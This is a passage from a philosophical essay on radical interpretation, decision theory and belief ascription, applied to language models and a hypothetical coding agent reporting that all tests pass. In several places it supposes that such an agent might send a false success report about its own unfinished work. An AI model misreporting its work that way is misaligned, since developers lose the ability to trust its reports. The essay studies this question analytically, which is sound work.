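The comparison works well for the arithmetic device if we only want to know when the device is right. Replacing each *k* with 2*ᵏ* and addition with multiplication turns true equations into true ones and false equations into false ones. But it also changes which numbers the equations are about, so we can't use the comparison to determine whether the device has a concept of addition rather than multiplication.

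If a permutation like Putnam's changes what "tests" and "pass" refer to, the coding agent's report is also still true in exactly the situations where all 214 tests pass. So the permutation doesn't make it harder for the developer to work out whether the agent believed the report. But it does make it harder to work out whether the agent has the concept of a test or of whatever the permutation swaps for a test. Claims about an agent's concepts are therefore harder to settle than claims about its beliefs.

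How much worse depends on how finely we distinguish beliefs. If the content of a belief is just the set of situations in which it is true, both interpretations ascribe the same belief. On the standard view that Chalmers starts from, propositions consist of concepts, so changing the concepts changes the belief. Anyone who holds that view and accepts Davidson's reply must accept that there is often no fact about exactly which proposition a speaker believes, only about which group of closely matched propositions it belongs to.

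Davidson's reply doesn't cover conflicts over whether a belief is true, since switching temperature scales never changes whether a pond is frozen. Lewis's *New Work* (1983) describes a way to produce such conflicts. For example, the coding agent could receive the same evidence and do the same things in two possible situations, one where a backup folder it never opens is intact and one where the folder is corrupt. A sensible interpretation might give the agent credence 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second. A second interpretation swaps these credences, along with the values the agent places on the two situations. The agent's actions have the same expected value under both interpretations, so they make equal sense, but under the second the agent believes that the folder is corrupt. One of the two beliefs is false, so no conversion rule can reconcile the interpretations.

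Lewis concluded from this that interpreters need some constraint beyond fit with the behavioural evidence. Several philosophers have proposed one, or have argued that the rival interpretations were never serious candidates.

### Breaking a code

A solution to a newspaper cryptogram that turns a long string of gibberish into sensible English is almost certainly the right one. Dennett uses this to argue that genuine ties between good interpretations are very unlikely. Haugeland's arithmetic machine illustrates the same idea.

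Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, showed in 1949 how to calculate how long a message has to be before it is likely to have only one solution. He called this length the unicity distance. In a simple substitution cipher, the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another letter throughout the message. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, ways to do this. Picking out one of them takes log₂(26!) bits of information, which is about 88 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.)

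The message supplies this information because English is predictable. If all 26 letters were equally likely at every position, each would carry log₂(26), or 4.7, bits. In ordinary English each letter carries only about 1.5 bits, because "q" nearly always comes before "u", few words contain "zx", and so on. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English. The unicity distance is therefore:

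88 bits ÷ 3.2 bits per letter ≈ 28 letters

Each additional letter divides the number of wrong solutions that look like English by about 9. Around 20 million should remain after 20 letters, and fewer than one after 28. After 40 letters, the chance that even one remains is about one in a trillion.

The figure of 3.2 bits describes English, and the calculation assumes that the hidden text is in a known language. A code-breaker who didn't know the language, or what its speakers talked about, could not tell a sensible solution from a senseless one.

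The number of solutions the code-breaker allows also matters. If the sender shifts every letter by a new random amount, identifying the key takes 4.7 bits per letter, but the message supplies only 3.2. The message could then stand for any English text of the same length, however long it is. A manual that translators can adjust freely for each new sentence is like that cipher, but Quine's rival manuals are more constrained. The rules that turn rabbits into rabbit stages and replace *k* with 2*ᵏ* are both short, and more text makes neither less likely.

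The code-breaking reply is also limited because solving a cryptogram yields English text, and Putnam's argument is about what English words refer to. A code-breaker who recovers the sentence "a cat is on a mat" has not shown that "cat" refers to cats.

### Translation without a dictionary

In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) ask when a program could translate an unknown communication system, such as the calls of sperm whales, into English without ever seeing the same message in both. Their program has a collection of messages, a limited family of possible translators, and a prior, which measures how plausible any English text is. It chooses the translator whose outputs are most plausible overall.

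They illustrate the idea with three Welsh sentences: "bwytaodd siarc siarc", "bwytaodd eog bennog" and "bwytaodd siarc eog". The reader knows four English sentences: sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, and herring eat mysidacea (small shrimp-like animals). "Bwytaodd" is in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". Only "siarc" occurs twice in one sentence, as only "sharks" does in English, so it should mean "shark". The other thing a "siarc" eats is an "eog", so "eog" should be salmon. An "eog" eats "bennog", so "bennog" should be herring.

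If we remove "bwytaodd siarc siarc", we know only that a siarc eats an eog and an eog eats a bennog. The three words could still mean shark, salmon and herring, in that order, but they could also mean salmon, herring and mysidacea. "Siarc" could then mean either "shark" or "salmon", and repeating the two remaining sentences a million times would not settle which.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove a general result about randomly generated languages of this sort. With high probability, the share of messages that the program mistranslates is at most some constant multiple of

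log *n* / (α²*d*) + (1/α)√(*r* log *n* / *m*)

where *n* is the number of things the English sentences are about, *r* the number the unknown language is about, *d* the average number of facts about each thing, *m* the number of messages, and α the amount of agreement between the two languages about what is true. More messages shrink only the second term. The first term shrinks if each thing figures in more facts, or if the languages agree on more of them. So a richer language is easier to translate, which may sound surprising, but the Welsh example shows why: there are fewer ways to match up two complicated patterns by accident.

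In a second result, the program may use any fixed family of translators, provided that some texts are nonsense in both languages, such as "I died 3 times tomorrow". The error depends on how many bits it takes to specify a translator. Simple translators are safer because there are fewer of them, so fewer could be wrong. For example, if a translator renders a whale's "reef" as "ocean basin", the result may sound fine in one paragraph. But eventually the whale will mention the sea turtles it saw there, and the translation will place them deep in the ocean, where there are no turtles.

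These results help when the problem is only underdetermination. They help less against Quine, because they assume that a correct translator exists and belongs to the family. Goldwasser and colleagues define the correct translator by imagining a mermaid fluent in both English and whale. Quine would say that a second, equally fluent mermaid might translate differently. Goldwasser and colleagues themselves mention that two beings could talk through a faulty translator and both find the conversation perfectly natural.

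A language model that writes English is in one respect much easier to interpret than a whale, because it learned from text written by people and shares a great deal of common ground with them. So "test" in the agent's report very probably doesn't mean "salmon".

### Natural properties

Lewis looked for the missing constraint in the things that words refer to. Some groups are natural, such as pieces of silver, which have much in common, while others are arbitrary, such as the coffee in a cup, a nearby sparrow and someone's left shoe. Lewis holds that this difference is in the world itself, and that natural groups are more eligible to be what a word refers to. The most natural properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. Other properties are less natural the longer their definitions in terms of these fundamental ones. For Lewis, the correct interpretation strikes the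 best balance between referring to natural things and properties and making what the speaker says come out true.

This gives a reason to reject most permutations. If "cat" refers to cherries in some situations and to cats in others, its meaning is far less natural than if it refers to cats in all of them. Lewis also applies the idea to a puzzle that Saul Kripke found in Wittgenstein. "Quaddition" is like addition for small numbers, but gives the answer 5 whenever one of the numbers is above some limit. Someone who has never added numbers that large has done nothing to show that he means addition rather than quaddition by "+". Lewis answers that the person doesn't need to show this. Addition is more natural, so he means addition unless he does something to indicate that he means quaddition.

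The swapped credences fail for a similar reason. Under Lewis's principle of charity, we presume that people expect unobserved things to be roughly like observed ones, so we need some positive support for an interpretation in which the agent expects unopened folders to be corrupt.

But naturalness does not rule out every rival. Lewis admits in a footnote that Quine's rabbit stages and undetached rabbit parts seem "only a little, if any, less eligible than rabbits themselves". He accepted moderate indeterminacy. For the arithmetic device, one could argue that addition is more natural than multiplication, since textbooks often define multiplication as repeated addition. But then naturalness would favour the wrong answer about the slide rule, and we would need to look at its users' habits to correct it.

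It is also hard to say how natural something is. A definition of "cat" in terms of mass and charge would be extremely long, and nobody has written one. J. R. G. Williams discusses three possible repairs in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*: macronaturalism, comparative naturalism and parochial eligibility. As its name suggests, parochial eligibility depends on the interpreter's own outlook. That would be convenient for people who interpret each other, but a different kind of interpreter could then reach a different answer about the same speaker.

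In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams tries to explain the preference for natural properties by the requirement that an interpretation should make people reasonable. Someone who has seen many green emeralds, for example, will expect the next one to be green. But those emeralds were also "grue", where anything first observed before the year 2100 is grue if it is green, and anything else is grue if it is blue. It would be unreasonable to conclude that emeralds first observed from 2100 onwards will be blue, so an interpretation that makes the person reasonable will ascribe thoughts about green rather than grue. The idea is attractive because it doesn't need a separate principle about naturalness, but it does need an account of which generalisations are reasonable, and the difficulties with codifying rationality apply to that as well.

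### White rabbits

In "Identity and Predication" (1975), Gareth Evans tried to rule out rabbit parts with a different argument, based on how words combine. Suppose the linguist finds that people accept "white gavagai" when a rabbit is white all over, but not when a brown rabbit has a white tail. If "gavagai" applied to undetached rabbit parts and "white" to white things, they should accept the phrase in both cases, because a white tail is a white rabbit part.

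Someone who translates "gavagai" as "rabbit part" can say that "white" applies to parts of white animals. But people also talk about white huts and white stones, so the translation of "white" has to become more complicated, as does the translation of every other word that combines with "gavagai". Taking "gavagai" to apply to whole rabbits explains the same behaviour more simply. Williams (2008), in *Gavagai again*, counts Evans's argument among several proposed counterexamples to Quine, and notes that other philosophers have suggested ways to repair the rival schemes.

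Evans shows that some rival interpretations are more complicated than they first look. Whether that makes them wrong depends on whether simplicity is a guide to the correct interpretation or only a convenience. Lewis's principle of Generativity already includes a preference for simple rules, and if speakers have an internal mechanism for combining words, a simpler theory may be a better guess about how it works. Quine, however, regards the preference for giving short words simple meanings as a useful policy for linguists, not a law about how people speak.

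### Searle's first-person objection

In "Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person" (1987), John Searle rejected the argument's starting premise, that behaviour is all there is to meaning. He objected that each of us knows in our own case that "rabbit" means rabbit and not rabbit stage. If an argument from behaviour implies that there is no difference between the two meanings, then meaning involves more than behaviour. In a passage from the same year, quoted in Language Log's *Gavagai and TZQQA*, Quine held that "in linguistics one has no choice" about being a behaviourist, because everyone learns a language by observing what other people say and do.

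Searle can fairly reply that how we learn a language doesn't limit what we can mean once we have learned it. It is less clear what first-person knowledge of meaning consists of. The sentence "By 'rabbit' I mean rabbits, not rabbit stages" is true on the usual interpretation, but it is also true on a permuted one if "rabbit stages" and "mean" also change what they refer to. Searle would say that he knows what he means directly, without inferring it from any sentence. Readers who share that conviction will think he has refuted Quine, but others will ask how introspection could tell a rabbit from a series of rabbit stages.

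Even if Searle is right about people, his reply does little to help someone interpret a language model. The developer can ask the coding agent what it meant by "all tests pass", and it may answer that it meant what the developer means by those words. But the developer has no access to the agent's point of view, if it has one, and so has to interpret that answer too.

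## Can an agent's beliefs be separated from its desires and its mistakes?

Davidson's example of a speaker who calls emeralds "blue" showed that changing the meanings we attribute to a speaker's words can compensate for changing the beliefs we attribute to the speaker. Changing the desires we attribute can do the same, and decision theorists have worked out exactly how.

Suppose that running the tests again takes the coding agent 1 unit of effort, and that it considers sending a false report as bad as spending *L* units of effort. The more it cares about accuracy, the higher *L* is. If its credence that the tests pass is *p*, skipping the run has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, so it should skip the run if this is less than 1. A careless agent with credence 0.99 and *L* = 50 should skip it, because 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. An indifferent agent with credence 0.6 and *L* = 2 should also skip it,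 because 0.4 × 2 = 0.8.

The developer could make test runs cheaper until the agent starts to repeat them. If the agent starts when a run costs 0.8 units, then (1 − *p*)*L* is 0.8. But a credence of 0.6 with *L* = 2 gives that product, and so does a credence of 0.99 with *L* = 80. To separate *p* from *L*, the developer needs to see the agent make other kinds of choices.

### Savage's theorem

The statistician Leonard Savage showed in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) which choices would be enough. He described an act by the outcome it would have in each possible state of the world. Its expected utility is the sum, over all the states, of the agent's credence in the state times the utility of the outcome there:

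EU(act) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(outcome of the act in *s*)

The main idea is to offer the same prize for different events. Someone who would rather have £10 if it rains than £10 if a coin lands heads presumably thinks rain is more likely than heads. We can replace the coin with a draw from 100 tickets and change the number of winning tickets until the person doesn't mind which bet they get. If that happens at 63 winning tickets, their credence in rain is 0.63. Once we know their credences, we can use their choices between gambles to work out how much they value each outcome.

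For this to work, the person's preferences must satisfy several axioms. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states must not affect which act the person prefers. Replacing an outcome with a better one must never make an act worse, and the prize must not affect which event the person would rather bet on. Savage also needed some technical axioms, which require infinitely many states. He proved that if preferences satisfy all the axioms, exactly one probability function represents them as maximising expected utility. The utilities are also unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as on a temperature scale.

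However, the proof covers only utilities that depend on the outcome and not on the state in which the person receives it.

### The same bets with different credences

Suppose someone doesn't mind whether they get £10 if it rains or £10 if it stays dry. If the £10 has utility *x* in both states, their credence in rain must be 0.5. But they might instead have credence 0.8 in rain and value the £10 at 0.625*x* if it rains and 2.5*x* if it is dry:

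| | Credence 0.5 in rain | Credence 0.8 in rain |
|---|---|---|
| £10 if it rains | 0.5 × *x* = 0.5*x* | 0.8 × 0.625*x* = 0.5*x* |
| £10 if it is dry | 0.5 × *x* = 0.5*x* | 0.2 × 2.5*x* = 0.5*x* |
| £10 either way | *x* | *x* |

A person could reasonably value money four times as much on a dry day, for example if they want to spend it at an outdoor market that closes when it rains.

The trick works for any number of states. Take the original credences *p* and utilities *u*, and choose any other probability function *q* that is above zero wherever *p* is. Then replace the utility of each outcome *o* in each state *s* with

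*v*(*o*, *s*) = [*p*(*s*) / *q*(*s*)] × *u*(*o*)

Multiplying by *q*(*s*) gives back *p*(*s*) × *u*(*o*), so every act has the same expected utility as before. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that *q* may have very little in common with *p*, and can even reverse which of two events the agent thinks is more likely. Offering more bets doesn't help tell *p* from *q*. Watching how the person's bets change after a weather forecast doesn't help either, because the forecast changes both sets of credences in step and the fraction still cancels.

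Some state-dependent desires show up in choices. Someone who would rather bet on rain to win an umbrella, but on dry weather to win sun cream, violates Savage's axiom that the prize shouldn't affect which event a person prefers to bet on. Wakker and Zank (1999), in *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space*, showed that dropping this axiom gives a theory that allows state-dependent utilities. But the person with the outdoor market violates none of the axioms, because dry weather multiplies the value of every prize by the same amount. Savage's theorem would assign that person credence 0.5 when their real credence was 0.8. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, note that standard representation theorems cannot correctly represent such people, and that we are arguably like them.

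A defender of Savage can answer that we described the outcomes too loosely. "£10 with the market open" is a different outcome from "£10 with the market closed", and the value of each may be the same in any weather. This describes what the person wants sensibly, but the theorem also needs preferences over acts that produce any outcome in any state, including an act that gives the person £10 with the market open when it rains. If the market never opens in the rain, it isn't clear what a preference about that act would be.

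### Davidson's unified theory

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed a theory that doesn't need such acts, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the theorem behind it. In this theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much it would welcome learning that they are true. The value of a proposition is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is if the proposition is true.

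Davidson built on this theory when he added desire to radical interpretation. In *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, he holds that we can't analyse belief, desire or meaning in terms of the other two, so an interpreter has to work out all three together. The interpreter starts by observing which of two sentences a speaker would rather have true, without knowing what either means. Patterns in these preferences help identify logical words such as "not". The interpreter then works out the speaker's credence in each sentence and how much the speaker wants it to be true. Finally, the interpreter works out what the sentences mean from what changes these credences.

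A speaker's preferences could reveal their credences. We can assign the value 0 to a sentence that is bound to be true, because learning it is no news. The values of "it rains" and "it does not rain", weighted by the speaker's credences, must then average 0. If rain has value 3 and no rain has value −1, the speaker's credence in rain must be 0.25, because 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0.

But the speaker's preferences only rank the sentences, and other numbers produce the same ranking. For example, we can multiply the credence in every proposition by 1 + *V*/2, where *V* is its value, and divide its value by the same amount:

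| | Original numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Credence in rain | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Value of rain | 3 | 1.2 |
| Credence in no rain | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Value of no rain | −1 | −2 |

The new credences still obey the laws of probability, and the preference ranking of propositions stays the same, as long as every proposition the speaker considers possible has an original value above −2. Preferences therefore don't determine whether the speaker thinks rain is more likely than not. Steele and Stefánsson (2020) explain in *Notes to Decision Theory* that this kind of reversal has to be possible because two probability functions that put all the propositions in Jeffrey's theory in the same order of probability would be the same function.

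A discussion of *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* mentions two ways to make the credences unique. One is to assume there is no limit to how good or bad things can be for the agent. The other is to add the agent's judgements about which propositions are more likely. An interpreter could perhaps find out which of two unknown sentences a speaker thinks is more likely, but would then be starting with some evidence about belief as well as preference.

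### Does the agent really have these credences?

Even a unique set of numbers might not describe the agent's mind. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) showed that preferences that fit ordinary credences also fit credences that break the laws of probability. In his example, each credence *p* becomes 9*p* + 1, so an impossible event gets 1 and a certain one gets 10. The agent also evaluates acts by a different rule, which multiplies each outcome's utility by its new credence, subtracts the utility once, and adds up the results. Every act then scores nine times its old expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices.

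This looks like a change of units, like switching from Celsius to Fahrenheit, and *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that it is one. A single formula converts the old credences into the new ones whatever the agent wants, and adjusting the rule to match preserves the rest of the theory. In the rain example, however, no formula has to connect *p* with *q*, and the new utilities depend on the old credences as well as the old utilities. So the two interpretations of the person with the £10 describe different states of mind.

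Zynda concluded that only the features shared by all the representations are real. On his view, an agent can really think that rain is more likely than snow, but there is no fact about how much more likely the agent thinks it is. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of the difference matters. We would readily bet that 2 + 2 = 4 rather than that George W. Bush is an alien, but we might hesitate between betting that Bush is an alien and betting that Dick Cheney is. The natural explanation is that our credences differ greatly in the first case and only slightly in the second.

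They also object to the step from "can be represented as" to "is". A bank machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, but it isn't one. In another example, a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged, so the theorem still assigns him his old credences, which he no longer has.

An interpretationist can reply that this case is impossible. If Holmes would still make all the same choices, he still has the same beliefs. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this assumes a connection between belief and preference that the theorem doesn't prove. If the assumption is empirical, the evidence is against it. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer. Other theories predict such choices better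 than expected utility does. If the assumption is instead a definition of "credence", people whose preferences violate the axioms have no credences.

This is a strong objection to inferring exact credences from choices. It is a weaker objection to everyday interpretation, which needs only rough credences and can use other evidence, such as what the person has just seen.

### When the agent may be irrational

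People also make mistakes, and an interpreter who doesn't know which mistakes an agent makes can explain its behavior with even more combinations of beliefs and desires. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) studied this problem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, for programs that try to learn what people want by watching them.

The paper describes an agent's behaviour as a policy, which specifies what the agent does in every situation. A reward function gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. A planner turns a reward function into a policy, and includes all the agent's reasoning, biases and false beliefs. The observer's task is to find the planner and reward function that produced the policy. The observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't help.

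It turns out that any reward function fits any policy, because we can always pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and produces that policy. Three of the pairs that always fit are especially simple. Applied to the coding agent, they are:

| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the report |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest reward | 1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | The agent wanted to send exactly that message at that moment |
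| Always takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 for whatever the agent in fact does, 0 for anything else | The agent wanted to do anything except send the message |
| Produces the same policy for every reward function | 0 for everything | The agent wanted nothing |

The opposite of a sensible interpretation can also fit the same behavior. Suppose we think a chess player wants to win and usually plays well, with an occasional blunder. Her games are equally consistent with her wanting to lose and being very bad at it, with an occasional success. A program that tried to help her without further assumptions could do great harm. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier theorem which implies that, whatever the program does, its loss under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible loss.

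Most people would reject these interpretations as contrived and look for a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the planner and reward function. Their argument has three steps:

1. Any program for a pair that fits becomes a program for the policy if we add a short instruction to apply the planner to the reward function.
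2. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three pairs in the table.
3. Each of the three is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits.

An interpretation and its opposite are also almost equally simple, because reversing the reward function and the planner takes only a few instructions. The number depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible interpretation was a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, in which all these operations are short.

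They also argue, without a proof, that the sensible interpretation is much more complex than the ones in the table. It has to specify how far each choice departs from what the person really wants, including details such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so the policy alone doesn't seem to contain this information. But even if the sensible interpretation were as simple as any other, we couldn't use simplicity to determine whether the chess player wants to win or lose.

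### Charity as an extra assumption

Yet people often agree about what a chess player wants and when she has made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share some assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions and say we can't learn them from observation alone.

The principle of charity is an assumption of this kind. If an interpretation has to make the agent mostly reasonable, we can reject the planner that always does the worst thing and the one that ignores what the agent wants. But the first planner in the table makes the agent perfectly rational, since the agent always gets exactly what it wants. To reject that interpretation, we need the part of Lewis's Charity about desires, because hardly anyone would want, for its own sake, to type one particular sentence after editing some date code. Wilder, who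 studies decision-making by language models, similarly concludes that ascribing beliefs requires some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe, because sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences can explain any behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann write as if a person has a true set of goals and the observer needs help to find it, which makes the problem one of underdetermination. Charity has a different purpose for Davidson, because he thinks being mostly reasonable is part of having beliefs and desires. An interpretation that makes a speaker perverse throughout therefore isn't a serious candidate. On either view, an interpreter needs some idea of what the agent would normally want, and we have little idea of that for a language model.

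### Payoffs, speech and internal states

A developer can try to avoid this difficulty by specifying what the agent should want. Suppose the developer gives the coding agent 1 point for correctly reporting that all the tests pass, deducts *L* points for reporting this falsely, and gives 0 points for saying "I haven't checked". To get the most points on average, the agent should report success only if *p*, its credence that all the tests pass, is greater than *L*(1 − *p*). If the agent stops reporting success when the developer raises *L* to 4, its credence is 0.8.

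This assumes that the agent cares about the points and weighs lost points as heavily as gained ones. If it gives lost points half as much weight, the same behaviour implies a credence of only about 0.67. To check, the developer could also offer bets on a draw from a box in which 80% of the tickets win. An agent that weighs gains and losses equally should stop betting on a win when *L* reaches 4, while one that gives losses half weight should stop when *L* reaches 8. The check works if the agent believes what the developer tells it about the box and treats both tasks alike. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue by Jessica Hullman, includes the more basic worry that a language model may not respond to a scoring rule in its prompt at all. Researchers can test this, and some have given models decision tasks with stated payoffs.

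If the person with the £10 also says "It will probably rain", that favours credence 0.8 over 0.5. But what an agent says is part of its policy, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to speech too. We could interpret the person as wanting to mislead us, or as trying to tell the truth and always failing. To rule out these interpretations, we need Lewis's assumption that speech normally expresses belief, which is safer for someone chatting about the weather than for the coding agent. The agent's answers to other questions, especially ones where it has nothing to gain from a false answer, would be better evidence than what it says it believes.

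The result doesn't cover what an observer could learn from inside the agent, because it describes a planner only by which policy it produces for each reward function. Two programs could make the same bets on the weather while storing different numbers. One stores 0.5 as the probability of rain and *x* as the value of £10 in either weather. The other stores 0.8 as the probability of rain, and values £10 at 0.625*x* if it rains and 2.5*x* if it stays dry. A programmer could tell them apart by changing their inputs. A new forecast should change the 0.8, and news that the market will stay open in the rain should change the 0.625*x*. A third program could make the same bets while storing only the products, 0.5*x* for each bet, and adjusting them directly after either kind of news. A programmer who inspected every number in it would find no separate credence in rain.

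## Do belief ascriptions predict what current models do?

For an interpretationist, the coding agent believes that the tests pass if ascribing that belief helps predict what it does across many situations. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested such ascriptions on nine language models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. They asked each model many questions that depended on the same unknown fact and checked whether a single degree of belief could account for its answers.

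### One hidden number per case

The study used 500 cases in each of three domains. In the first, the model read a patient's profile, and the unknown fact was whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, where most players try to work out who is secretly a werewolf, and the unknown fact was whether a particular player was a werewolf. In the third, it read the materials of a social science experiment and had to predict which of two groups gave the higher average answer. In one experiment, for example, participants read about either a rising stock market or a ranking of phone networks, then rated how well blue-collar workers had done that year.

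Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs for each case. Three were reports of how likely the fact was: a number between 0 and 1, a choice among five ranges, and a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these came without further instructions, and the other twelve came in three framings:

| Framing | One of the four versions, for kidney disease |
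|---|---|
| Threshold | Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3% |
| Bet | Gain 2 points if the patient has the disease, lose 1 point if not |
| Costs | Missing a sick patient costs twice as much as screening a healthy one |

An agent that maximises its expected score should give the same answer in all three framings, because "yes" is the better answer in each when the probability is above one third. The other versions had thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%, with matching bets and costs.

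Smolin and Wilder then assumed that behind the 16 outputs for each case there is one hidden number *z* between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision *j*, the formula is

ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

where logit(*z*) = ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)] is the log-odds of the belief. It is 0 when *z* is 0.5, positive above that and negative below it. Together, α*ⱼ* and β*ⱼ* set the belief at which the model is equally likely to say yes or no, and β*ⱼ*, which has to be positive, sets how sharply its answers change around that point.

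If α is 0 and β is 3 for a vote to eliminate a suspect in Werewolf, the model votes against the suspect 7% of the time when *z* is 0.3 and 77% of the time when *z* is 0.6. If β were only 0.5, those figures would be 40% and 55%, and knowing the belief would hardly help predict the vote.

The probability that the model gives as a number varies randomly, following a beta distribution with an average of *z*. The two multiple-choice reports follow a formula like the one for decisions.

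Without these restrictions, a single number could encode any pattern of answers. Wilder has argued that predictability isn't enough for belief, since many systems without beliefs are perfectly predictable. The answers have to depend on *z* the way an agent's choices depend on its beliefs. A positive β*ⱼ* is a simple version of that requirement, because it means the model answers "yes" more often the more likely it thinks the fact is.

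### How accurate the predictions were

Smolin and Wilder used most of the cases to estimate the coefficients and kept a fifth for testing. For each test case, they inferred *z* from the three reports alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions. They then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the reports.

The measure of accuracy was concordance, which is how often the predictions put two cases in the right order; guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 across the three domains, and the predictions explained 60–90% of the variation in the outputs. Predictions were much less accurate for weaker models, and accuracy broadly rose with general capability.

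Replacing the straight line with a more flexible curve, or adding a second hidden number for each case, made almost no difference. The second number could have captured, for example, patients for whom a model gave extra weight to avoiding a missed diagnosis. There is therefore little sign that the models' preferences varied from case to case in a way that one degree of belief would miss.

Smolin and Wilder also tested whether their method could predict kinds of decision it had not been fitted to. For this they used a version of the formula with one α and one β for all three framings, and put in the threshold τ*ⱼ* that each prompt implied:

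ln[Pr(yes) / Pr(no)] = α + β × [logit(*z*) − logit(τ*ⱼ*)]

They fitted this on two framings and predicted the third, then did the same with the three domains, and finally did both at once. For the most capable models, the predictions still ranked cases almost perfectly and explained roughly 60–80% of the variation. For weaker models, accuracy dropped a lot. This is the study's best evidence for ascribing beliefs. It means an observer who has only studied a strong model's decisions about kidneys and survey experiments can infer its degree of belief about a Werewolf suspect from some of its answers, and use that to predict its other answers.

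An observer may not need many answers. For the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive accuracy (above chance) that Smolin and Wilder got from using all the other outputs. So asking a strong model for its degree of belief works well for questions like these. But these tasks gave models no reason to misreport, and a coding agent reporting on its own unfinished work might have one.

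The three framings also showed how well the models followed instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra switched from "no" to "yes" close to the thresholds in its prompts. Weaker models switched further from the thresholds, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to say "yes" under the equivalent threshold. That may be a framing effect, or it may be risk aversion, which wouldn't be irrational. Smolin and Wilder suggest that even the weaker models have degrees of belief, but do not necessarily hold them as probabilities.

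### What the fit leaves open

The yes-or-no decisions can show which of two suspects a model thinks is more likely to be a werewolf. They can't show how likely it thinks either one is. To see why, take any number *c* and any positive number *k*, and replace logit(*z*) with *c* + *k* × logit(*z*) in every case. Then replace β*ⱼ* with β*ⱼ*/*k* and α*ⱼ* with α*ⱼ* − *c*β*ⱼ*/*k*. The right-hand side of the first formula becomes

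(α*ⱼ* − *c*β*ⱼ*/*k*) + (β*ⱼ*/*k*) × [*c* + *k* × logit(*z*)] = α*ⱼ* + β*ⱼ* × logit(*z*)

which is what it was before. Every decision is exactly as probable as it was, so no number of further decisions of this kind could favour one set of beliefs over the other. Here is the example of the Werewolf vote again, with *c* = 0 and *k* = 2:

| | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about suspect A | 0.60 | 0.69 |
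| Belief about suspect B | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| β | 3 | 1.5 |
| Chance of voting against A | 77% | 77% |
| Chance of voting against B | 7% | 7% |

Changing *c* can move a belief across 0.5. For example, if *c* is ln 2 and *k* is 1, all the odds double and a belief of 0.40 becomes 0.57.

Smolin and Wilder avoid this problem by using the stated probability to set the scale. They require *z* to be the average of the numbers the model would state, so a model that typically says 0.60 has a belief of 0.60. This is a sensible but charitable assumption, much like Lewis's assumption that speech normally expresses belief. A model could make all the same decisions if it believed things to degree 0.69 but always reported 0.60, with matching distortions elsewhere on the scale.

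The version with instructed thresholds needs less charity. We know the thresholds because the experimenters chose them, and β multiplies the log-odds of the threshold as well as the log-odds of the belief. If we doubled the log-odds of every belief, we would have to halve β, and the formula would then predict too small a change when the threshold rose from 10% to 20%. This means that *k* has to be 1. But *c* can still be anything, because a change in α makes up for it. With *c* = ln 2, the belief at which the model switches to "yes" changes like this:

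| Instructed threshold | Switching point if α = 0 | Switching point if all odds are doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% |
| 20% | 20% | 33% |
| 33.3% | 33.3% | 50% |

On the first interpretation, the model follows its instructions exactly. On the second, it thinks every patient is more likely to be ill than it does on the first, but it also requires a higher probability than the instructions specify. Both interpretations predict the same decisions, just as state-dependent utilities allowed different credences to fit the same bets on rain. To choose the first, we have to assume that the model follows its instructions.

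The two interpretations agree about ratios of odds. If the odds that one patient is ill are four times the odds for another on the first interpretation, they are on the second too. If we follow Davidson's comparison with temperature scales, the ratios are facts about what the model believes, but the exact probabilities are not. Even the ratios depend on the assumption that the model responds to an instructed threshold as strongly as to its own belief. They would be wrong for a weak model that partly ignores the threshold.

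### Bets that contradict stated beliefs

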